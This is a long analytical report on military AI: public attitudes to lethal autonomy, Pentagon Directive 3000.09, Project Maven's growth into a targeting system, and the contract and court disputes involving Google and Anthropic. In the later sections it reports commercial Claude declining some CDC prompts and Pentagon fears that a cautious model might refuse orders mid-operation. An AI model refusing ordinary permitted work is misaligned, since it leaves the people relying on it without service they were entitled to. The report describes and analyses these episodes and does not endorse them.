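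In all nine countries, which have very different political systems, average support was higher for the three non-lethal uses than for the three lethal ones. The gap was widest in the European samples and smaller in China and Taiwan, where support was higher overall.

People did not reject lethal uses. The autonomous weapon was the least popular use in every country, but its average support fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, but the middle of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4.) Picking targets for air strikes and suggesting attacks had more support. People who supported lethal uses also tended to support non-lethal ones, and a statistical model that treated these as two separate attitudes fitted the answers only slightly better than one that treated them as a single attitude.

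Autonomy alone had a weaker effect. The three non-lethal uses got similar ratings, even though the AI acted alone in one of them. Among the lethal uses, support fell with each step away from human control, and the drop from a person in the loop to no person at all was larger than for the non-lethal uses. The public seems to object most to uses that are both lethal and autonomous.

The researchers also asked whether people objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions. On a standardised scale where 0 means no link, this objection was almost unrelated to support for the six uses taken together (−0.02), but was clearly linked to lower support for the autonomous weapon (−0.17). Believing that AI benefits society was much more strongly linked to support, even for that weapon (0.74).

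The survey is decent support for keeping "lethal" in a definition of autonomous weapons. It is much weaker support for a company rule that forbids killing and allows everything else, because most respondents' unease did not extend to lethal use with a person in charge. The survey left out countries at war, such as Ukraine, and described the autonomous weapon as a defence system. The researchers expect an offensive one would have met more principled opposition.

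The survey's division of the six uses into lethal and non-lethal is also open to question. It counts finding enemy supply routes as non-lethal and finding targets for air strikes as lethal. An army that finds a supply route may well bomb it, so the first use can be an early step in the same kill chain as the second. The non-lethal group may have received higher ratings partly because its descriptions stop before anyone fires.

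### Directive 3000.09

The United States has had its own rules since 2012, in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon replaced the original text in January 2023, and Sari still works from the 2023 version, as do Lundgren and Wood. Its definition of an autonomous weapon system is almost the same as the Red Cross's and does not mention lethality.

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban lethal autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. A commander can exercise that judgment earlier, when deciding where to send the weapon, for how long and against what. If the weapon cannot complete its engagements within the commander's intended limits, it must stop or request further operator input. The directive leaves open how much judgment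 is appropriate. OpenAI's phrase "appropriate human judgment", which its head of national security policy traced to the Pentagon, is similarly flexible.

New autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before the armed forces field them. Systems are exempt if they apply "non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets", meaning they affect equipment without physically striking it. The 2012 text gave some forms of electronic attack as an example.

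"Non-lethal" adds little to that phrase. The limits to equipment and to non-kinetic force would already exclude almost every weapon that kills directly, and they are easier to check in advance. The directive also exempts certain operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks, provided that they engage only equipment. Those weapons fire live ammunition, and their debris can kill people. Their exemption depends on the target, the defensive role and the supervision, not on lethality.

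The Geneva definition and the directive therefore sort the same machines differently.

| System | Geneva definition, September 2026 | Pentagon's senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Munition that searches for enemy radars and dives on them | Covered, since a radar may have a crew | Required for a new weapon |
| Drone that picks out people and fires a Taser at them | Probably covered, since Tasers have killed | Required, since it targets people |
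| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a ship | Covered on Lundgren and Wood's reading, since debris can kill | Exempt |
| Drone that finds and jams enemy radios | Probably not covered | Exempt |
| Software that proposes targets for an officer to approve | Not covered | Not required |

Neither set of rules applies to the software in the last row, however many people or buildings it sorts into targets and non-targets.

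## Project Maven, from video labelling to target lists

The best-known targeting software of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which American officers use to find targets and send them to the units that fire. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by labelling objects in drone video. Google supplied part of the labelling software and called the work "non-offensive". That was a fair description of the software on its own, but Google's staff could learn little from it about how the Pentagon would use the labels.

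### What Google supplied

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven in April 2017 with the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*. He asked first for software to detect and classify objects in drone video and alert analysts to them, in support of the campaign against Islamic State (ISIS).

The Pentagon had far more video than its analysts could watch. Allen (2017) explains that a team working around the clock could use only a fraction of one drone's footage, and that much of the work was counting cars and people and typing the totals into a spreadsheet. Outside experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem where no lives were at stake. By December 2017 analysts were using the first algorithms on real missions. According to UAS Vision, in a trial with a small ScanEagle drone, the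 software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time, and about 80% after a little more than a week of updates.

Google worked on Maven as a subcontractor of ECS Federal, a defence contractor, under terms that barred either company from publicising the deal without the other. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) puts Google's share at $15 million over 18 months and reports that its sales team expected the programme's budget to reach $250 million a year. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff the contract was worth only $9 million.

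The public learned of the work in March 2018 from Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. A Google spokesperson told them that the company was providing interfaces to TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning toolkit, for recognising objects in unclassified data, and that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only". Greene similarly assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons.

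All of this could be true if "offensive" refers only to what the software itself does, since it labelled images and people decided what to do about them. But the description was doubtful from the start if judged by the purpose the software served, because the analysts were supporting a bombing campaign. eWeek's *Google Putting AI Technology to Work Evaluating Military Drone Images* cites unnamed sources who told The Intercept that the technology would help analysts target strikes against ISIS.

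Google had some warning of this. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* reports a public speech in July 2017 in which Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the project, said that people and computers would together "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects" and that AI would not be selecting targets in combat any time soon. That October, Google's engineers met at an air base with the analysts who would use their software. An internal timeline obtained by The Intercept lists detection, classification and limited tracking as the initial focus, and "more challenging use-cases" as under consideration.

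### The protest and the 2018 principle

Thousands of employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the project and promise never to build "warfare technology". Trope reprints its main passages in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. The signers accepted Greene's assurances but thought they ruled out only "a narrow set of direct applications", because the technology "could easily be used to assist in these tasks" once Google had delivered it. About a dozen people resigned.

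The Intercept (2018) reported that Google told staff on 1 June 2018 that it would not renew the contract but would keep working until March 2019. Trope thinks Google probably had no right to stop sooner. Federal contracts usually require a supplier to keep working during a dispute, and a supplier that stops work damages the performance record that officials consult when awarding contracts. The text of Google's contract is not public, and a subcontractor's terms may differ. Still, a company that discovers an objectionable use halfway through a government contract may have to keep supplying it for months.

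Google published its AI Principles on 7 June. In them, it promised to stay out of weapons, and out of any other technology with the "principal purpose or implementation" of injuring people or directly facilitating their injury. Google's *Responsible Development of AI* uses "designed to" instead, so its version of the test covers only what a technology is designed to do.

Neither version clearly covers the labelling software. Its main purpose was to save analysts' time, and a strike happened only after an analyst had looked at the image and an officer had given the order. A strict reader could answer that the software "directly" facilitated the strike, because the analyst's finding was the reason for it. Google seems to have read the principle more narrowly. In early 2019 Kent Walker, its senior vice president for global affairs, told staff that another company would take over the image-recognition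 work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Google's ethics reviewers had approved the new supplier, and Walker called the transition consistent with the AI Principles, according to The Intercept (2019).

The Next Web's *Google’s principles for developing AI aren’t good enough* (2018) criticized the principles for having "more wiggle room than a pair of clown pants". They allowed other military work, and Google took some on. One later contract applied machine learning to drone images to find corrosion on Navy ships, using much the same technique that Maven had used to find trucks.

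### What the Maven Smart System does

Google was easy to replace. The head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit said in 2019 that 60 companies had applied for its latest AI project. ECS Federal was the integrator, a contractor that combines other companies' products into a system it sells to the government, and it added and dropped suppliers as needed. Palantir, a data-analysis company, began as one of these suppliers and became joint lead contractor when it took over the screens and the workflow. It has since built Anthropic's Claude into the system.

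*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the fullest public account of Maven's development. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one of the Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps refined the system. The exercises range from simulation to live fire at practice targets. The table compares the early labelling software with the system Probasco describes, along the steps of the kill chain.

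| Step | Labelling software, 2017–18 | Maven Smart System |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Flags people, vehicles and buildings in drone video | Highlights possible targets in images from drones, satellites and radar |
| Fix | Classifies the object | Combines data from many sensors to identify and locate it |
| Track | Follows some kinds of object, to a limited extent | Shows targets and friendly forces on a shared map |
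| Target | Nothing | Helps officers choose targets, match weapons to them and send strike requests for approval |
| Engage | Nothing | Passes the approved request to a firing unit, whose soldiers fire |
| Assess | Nothing | Stores damage assessments and connects firing units with the analysts who examine the damage |

The corps reported that its targeting cell, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. That comparison comes from exercises, and largely from people who had helped build the system, so it is weak evidence about error rates in combat. But even if the true saving in staff were a tenth as large, an army could run many more targeting cells with the same officers. Targeting also became faster. According to C4ISRNet, by August 2024 the corps could complete a "target pass", presumably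 the handover of a target to the unit that will strike it, in under a minute.

Use of the system has spread well beyond one corps. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that a five-year contract in May 2024 was to bring it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. The contract was worth $480 million, and AFCEA, a military communications association, reports that the Pentagon has since raised its ceiling to almost $1.3 billion.

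The United States then went to war with Iran. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official as saying that the number of users had risen from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven had helped the United States strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

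### How a label became part of a strike

In 2017, a label reading "truck" usually ended up in a count. In the Maven Smart System, the same kind of label highlights an image on an analyst's screen. If the analyst agrees that the truck may be a target, the same software sends the entry to the officer who chooses targets and then to a unit that can hit it. Engineers only have to connect the detector's output to the next person's screen, without retraining the detector or adding a definition of a target, so a company that supplied only the detector might see no difference in its product. Google's code may have been removed from Maven long ago, but the task it performed is still the first step in a longer process.

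Allen anticipated this in 2017. He wrote that counting cars was low-stakes work, but that analysts can use the same drone video to judge whether a person is directly taking part in hostilities, and therefore whether soldiers may lawfully attack them.

The change was deliberate. The Army first assigned a military intelligence brigade to work with Maven. Cukor had long wanted to tie intelligence more closely to operations, and he found allies in the 18th Airborne Corps, where an artillery officer led the work. Probasco describes "repurposing" the project's technology and money from intelligence analysis to artillery, which disrupted some of the intelligence agencies' plans for the funds. Flexible contracts made this easy because they let the team set new goals every 90 days instead of fixing requirements in advance.

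A supplier that asked in 2017 what its software was for would have received an honest answer that later became out of date. To keep up with new uses, it would have needed the right to be told of each change and the right to refuse it. Google had little chance of either, because it worked through another contractor and had announced its departure by mid-2018.

The finished system also shows a weakness in Google's 2018 wording. A targeting workflow that ends with an artillery battery looks like technology for directly facilitating injury, whether or not the video labelling did. But the Pentagon keeps adding functions. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes its AI chief, Stanley, as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems. Stanley now wants to connect it to logistics and supply chains. As those uses grow, it becomes easier to argue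 that injury isn't the system's principal purpose, even if it supports more strikes than before.

### The person who approves the strike

The usual reply is that the software doesn't kill anyone because a person still approves each strike. According to published accounts, the system organises data and requests, and commanders do make the decisions, within the Army's normal procedures. There is also evidence that soldiers don't simply trust the system. Probasco reports that operators switched algorithms off when they noticed their accuracy falling, and that soldiers who saw performance slip in changing weather worked with the developers to improve it.

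Those soldiers were judging an algorithm over days or weeks, though, which is different from judging a single target in the time available. Army leaders hope that firing units will be able to make 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people did only that, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. That would be long enough to reject a bus that the software had labelled as a missile launcher, but rarely long enough to find out who was inside a building.

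The figure is a goal, and more than one cell might share the work. The wartime numbers count actual strikes but are harder to interpret. Strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days come to about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. AFCEA cites reports of more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. However, many officers work at once, and planners had probably chosen many of the fixed targets well before the war, with time to check them. The totals don't show whether reviews were careful or hasty, but they make it hard to believe that a senior commander weighed each strike individually.

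Apart from the issue of time, the reviewer in the Maven Smart System usually starts from an image that the software has already highlighted, so the review is partly a decision about whether to reject the software's selection. Shoker notes that armed forces are still developing ways to test for over-reliance in teams of people and machines, and that there is no consensus on what adequate human supervision means in practice. The smaller staff probably matters too. Not all of the 2,000 people in the older cell were checking targets, but some of them handled the raw data and could have noticed an error before it reached the person who approved the strike.

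Without the software, Probasco writes, targeting is manual and full of openings for error. In *Project Maven*, from Harvard's D3, a former Army officer who chose targets from drone footage argues that separating legitimate targets from civilians was an enormous problem, and that Maven was meant to help with that. He may well be right that better labels save lives. But this is a reason to take part in targeting and do it well, so a company can't rely on it while also saying it has no part in targeting.

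### Google drops the principle

Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025. As background, Manyika and Hassabis (2025) wrote in *Responsible AI* that AI had become a general-purpose technology, as pervasive as mobile phones. Google also cited global competition for AI leadership. It argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security.

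The point about general-purpose technology does not explain much. Injuring people is not the principal purpose of a general-purpose model, so the old rule would have let Google sell one to the Pentagon. The rule restricted products built for targeting or weapons, and removing it allowed Google to make them. The argument about democracies is stronger, and Maven's history supports it to some extent, since Google's withdrawal did not stop the project or give Google any say in what it became. Peter Thiel, who had an interest in the matter as a co-founder of Palantir, made a blunter version of the argument in 2019, when he said that in a choice between the United States and China it is always ethical to work with the American government.

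Critics took the reversal as a sign that companies keep such promises only while they are convenient. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* presents it as evidence of how far the industry has strayed from its public commitments. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI and military conflict at Cambridge, told the outlet that the contracts show that the companies' values statements are illusory. Google kept the name "AI Principles" and in February 2026 still described its work as guided by the updated version (Google, 2026).

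### Google's Pentagon agreements

In July 2025 Google signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for the Pentagon, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The stated aim was to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Google also agreed to advise the Pentagon on AI strategy and to brief it on how adversaries use AI. The Intercept, which sued to obtain the paperwork, found a "System Oversight" section, its contents blacked out, in OpenAI's contract as amended in February 2026, but no such section in Google's documents. The government had not yet released the papers for Google's later classified work, so the lack of a section is weak evidence that Google has no oversight terms.

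More is known about the April 2026 deal, which extended Google's Gemini models to classified networks. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon* lists mission planning and weapons targeting among the classified uses. The agreement allows use for "any lawful government purpose". This kind of term, called an "any lawful use" clause, lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's own policy forbids it.

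During the negotiations, Google proposed a limit on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to The Information. The final text, quoted by The Next Web, says the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" either of these "without appropriate human oversight and control". It specifies that autonomous weapons include target selection. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions and must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

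These terms would permit everything in the Maven Smart System column of the table above, as long as the Pentagon considers the officer's approval "appropriate". In 2018 Google defended its part in Maven by saying the software only flagged images. Eight years later, its contract allows a model to select targets if a person supervises. The rule no longer separates lethal from non-lethal uses. Instead, it requires human control, and the customer interprets that requirement.

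It is also unclear whether that condition is legally binding. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google replied that it remains committed to the consensus between companies and government against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate oversight. The wording supports Turner's reading, since contracts normally say "shall not" when they forbid something. A court might still give the clause some weight, but Google would first have to learn of a violation on a classified network.

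Staff protest had less effect this time. More than 580 employees signed a letter urging Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse the arrangement, and the company confirmed the deal the next day. Tom's Hardware reports that Google had already withdrawn in February from a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, after an internal ethics review. A supplier can still decline to build a product even if it has no veto over how customers use its models. But nothing in the published terms would stop the Pentagon from using Gemini to help write software for a drone swarm that a person supervises.

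## Anthropic's limits and the military use of Claude

Google's contract lets the Pentagon judge whether human oversight is "appropriate". Two months before Google signed, Anthropic refused to drop its firmer bans on using its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The government responded by barring the company from military work. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other. The lawsuits made emails, memos and sworn statements public, which is why much more is known about this dispute than about Google's contract.

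### What Anthropic allowed and what it refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. The usage policy for these customers was looser than the commercial one and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. In talks that began in autumn 2025, Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions.

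Anthropic kept its bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on mass surveillance of Americans, but neither forbids killing as such. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives an example of what autonomy could mean in war: Claude "independently identifies and classifies an object as a military target", determines that the criteria for an attack are met and launches the strike. If an officer decides whether to fire, that example no longer applies, even if Claude found the target and suggested the weapon. The surveillance ban is also narrow, because it protects only Americans. Anthropic's public policy, which bans targeting software, suggests much stricter limits, but it did not govern this customer.

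Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the weapons limit mainly on grounds of reliability. Between December 2025 and March 2026 he exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's training and testing had not shown Claude to be safe for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He added that the proposed limits came from knowing how the models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the military's expertise. In a public statement on 26 February he described some uses as "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

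His objection to mass surveillance was more a matter of principle. He argued that AI could undermine democratic values and that it enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

Basing the weapons limit on reliability helps Anthropic because a developer knows more than its customer about how its model fails. But it also makes the limit temporary, since Anthropic loses its stated reason for refusing if a later Claude passes the right tests. The court record contains no threshold for passing. A customer with its own testers can also dispute a technical judgment more easily than a moral one.

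Amodei did not entirely separate the two kinds of argument. In a January essay he called for "bright red lines" on both surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic told the California court that giving up its limits would contradict its "deeply held values". So the Pentagon could reasonably suspect that better test results would not end the disagreement.

### Venezuela, Iran and Minab

The military has used Claude on the battlefield mostly through Palantir and the Maven Smart System. Much of what the public knows about this use comes from press reports, which the court record only partly confirms.

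| Event | On the record | Reported or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela, 3 January 2026 | An Anthropic executive commented to a Pentagon software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection | Press reports identify the operation as the Maduro raid and the vendor as Palantir. Claude's exact task is unclear |
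| Iran war, from late February 2026 | The military used "advanced AI tools", among them Maven | Press reports say that Claude proposed targets. How many is unknown |
| Strike on a school in Minab, Iran, 2026 | Amodei said that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude | Whether Claude had any part in it |

Axios reported in February that the military had used Claude in the Venezuela operation. Michael cited an episode of this kind as a reason to distrust Anthropic. He wrote that the company's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active operations, although the contract with the Pentagon's main contractor "clearly permitted" that use. Lin found nothing in the record showing whether the Anthropic executive doubted Claude's ability, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else. Michael also did not identify anything Anthropic had done to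 stop the operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, but press reports that it filed with the court described the company as raising concerns with Palantir.

Both sides therefore agreed that the operation was within the limits. What they disputed was the meaning of a supplier's question about it.

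The Iran war began within about a day of the government's ban on Anthropic, while the Pentagon was still using Claude under a six-month phase-out. According to press accounts, Claude proposed targets within Maven for officers to approve. The military has confirmed less, and its position, as reported in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, is that humans make the final decisions. The Pentagon credits Maven with 13,000 targets, but that figure does not show Claude's share, because Claude was only one component of the system.

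Amnesty International described the strike on the school in Minab as an unlawful American attack that killed 156 people, 120 of them children, and Human Rights Watch called for a war crimes investigation. In a Bloomberg interview in June, Amodei said Anthropic did not know whether Claude had been involved. He said that if Claude had been involved, that use would not have crossed the company's red lines.

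He was probably right, given how Anthropic had written those lines. They concern whether a person decides, not who dies or whether the strike is lawful. Under a rule against lethal use, judged by effect, a role in such a strike would be about the worst violation possible, but under Anthropic's contract it would not be a violation if a person had made the decision.

There is a decent defence of this. An AI developer can't investigate individual strikes, and the law of war already forbids attacks on schools that are not military objectives. Responsibility belongs to the people who chose the target and those who failed to check it. But anyone who makes this defence accepts much of the Pentagon's argument that the law and the chain of command should govern how the military uses a model.

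### The case for "any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, whom the administration calls the secretary of war, issued an AI strategy memo for his department. In a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The Pentagon had already asked Anthropic for such language in autumn 2025, when they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform.

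The Pentagon's first argument is that a private company should not set limits on the armed forces. Voters choose the president and Congress, and courts can review what they do, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers. In this view, a company that can forbid what the law allows has taken over a decision that belongs to the public. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He told Amodei on 24 February that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto.

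The Pentagon also argued that it couldn't fight a war if it had to consult a supplier, because commanders facing a missile attack would not have time. Michael said in a sworn statement that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its red lines. Joel Thayer, a lawyer who filed a brief for the government, argued more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but a vendor the military depends on should not reserve control over lawful uses.

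Even if Anthropic never interfered, a Claude trained to be cautious might refuse an order at a critical moment, and nobody can rule that out by inspecting the model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao of the D.C. Circuit called it "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

The argument from authority is the most persuasive of these, and Amodei accepted its premise when he wrote that the military, "not private companies", makes military decisions. But that premise does not oblige every supplier to sell every use. The Pentagon could have bought another model for the two forbidden purposes and kept Claude for everything else, or dropped Claude entirely. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

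A limit to "lawful" uses is also weaker here than it sounds. The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. On surveillance, Amodei's complaint was that the law had not caught up with AI.

The objection to consulting a supplier is strong against case-by-case approval, but Anthropic fixed its two limits in advance. Amodei said that the company had never objected to particular operations or tried to restrict its technology in an ad hoc way, and Lin found no evidence that it had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy. The emergency call that Michael described was a way to relax the limits, but it shows how hard such limits are to design. An officer has no lawful way to use the tool in an emergency if a ban has no exceptions, but exceptions require someone to grant them.

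### How the government excluded Anthropic

At the 24 February meeting, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he would label the company a supply chain risk unless it accepted "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires, to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

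Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic was to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months.

Congress created the "supply chain risk" label so that the Pentagon could keep compromised technology, such as equipment that a foreign intelligence service had tampered with, out of sensitive systems. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Hegseth applied the label to Anthropic under two laws and formally notified the company on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: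 "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic had to challenge the two labels in different courts, because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sole power to review actions under one of the laws.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
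| Who must pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | For Anthropic, label set aside | For the Pentagon, 2–1 |

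### The California judgment

Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech, denied it a proper hearing before imposing the penalty, and exceeded its authority under the law on supply chain risks. She rejected only a separate claim about presidential power and claims against some agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim measures.

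Much of the judgment depends on what Anthropic could do to a deployed model. The government's entire rationale for the label was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could do neither, and the government did not rebut it. Once a model is running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or read the prompts. To change anything, it must train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before approving it for use. By the summer the government had backed away from the claim about secret access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

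The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin treated this as an admission that it was punishing criticism. She also found the government's conduct hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. A few days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security. Michael had kept negotiating after the government applied the label. In April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, while news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had started deploying it.

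She concluded that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check". She wrote that the Pentagon could choose its vendor, but could not impose a government-wide ban and a contractor boycott because the vendor had argued with it in public. She did not say that the Pentagon had to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's terms. Even a complete victory in this case would have protected Anthropic from punishment without giving it any power to enforce its limits.

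### What "manipulate" means

A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other label. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Katsas said the court did not dispute Lin's reading of the statute in her case, but the 2018 law he was applying is broader. The case depended largely on the word "manipulate" in that law.

Under the 2018 law, a product is a risk if someone might "manipulate" how it is built or how it runs and so "deny" the customer its use. Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile actors. Katsas instead gave the words their broad dictionary senses. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by Burke Kappler for a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, gives these as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "to decline to grant or allow". Anthropic trains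 Claude to refuse certain tasks, so it arranges the product to decline some uses. The court did not doubt that the company meant well, but the definition "turns on *what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

As evidence, Katsas cited Anthropic's admission that it encodes restrictions into Claude. He noted that these restrictions had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users more than once, and that the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. He accepted that training happens before deployment, but said that the Pentagon could not keep using models "trapped in amber" and would need new versions, which Anthropic would train. He described a "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting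 of Anthropic* (2026).

That evidence mixes two kinds of restriction. The limits that the Pentagon wanted removed were clauses in a usage policy, which Lin described as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce technically. The refusals came from training or filters, so deleting the two clauses would not have made any model refuse less. In the one episode that the government kept citing in California, the ordinary commercial Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

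Katsas's point about future versions is harder to answer. The Pentagon tests each model, but a test might miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. The same could happen with any developer's models, so this is more a reason to improve testing than to single out Anthropic.

Henderson objected to the reading of the statute. She interpreted "manipulate", the last item in a list, in light of earlier items such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, Congress was concerned with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", not with a contractor that openly states its restrictions and keeps to them. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

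Her reading seems the better one, though the text gives the majority some support, since "maliciously" is attached to only one item in the list and "extract data" can describe an innocent act. But under the majority's definitions almost any software company manipulates its product, because a licence that caps the number of users is also a skilful arrangement that declines to allow something. Every major developer would meet the definition too, since they all train their models to refuse help with biological weapons. The remaining safeguard is that the secretary must find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The majority applied that safeguard gently, holding that Hegseth was entitled to make "a clean break" and did not have to examine every use of Claude by every contractor.

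The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation, so the First Amendment did not help the company. Lin had reached the opposite conclusion from much the same events. Each had evidence, because Hegseth's announcement attacked both Anthropic's terms of service and its "sanctimonious rhetoric".

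### The rehearing petition and the removal of Claude

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the panel relied on a dictionary when the legislative record pointed to a different kind of threat. Full courts seldom agree to rehear a panel's decision. But in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks this one probably will, since it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was apparently still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

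In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the label while it considered the case. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using the company's products, including in the Maven Smart System. A win for Anthropic on rehearing would lift the label, but it wouldn't require the Pentagon to use Claude again.

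### Enforcing a limit against a state

Anthropic's limits were in force from the start of its work with the Pentagon, and there is no public evidence that anyone broke them. The Pentagon accepted them for about a year. Its security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while the limits were in force, and in July 2025 Anthropic received the same kind of Pentagon contract as Google. So a state may accept a supplier's limits, at least while they don't forbid anything it badly wants to do.

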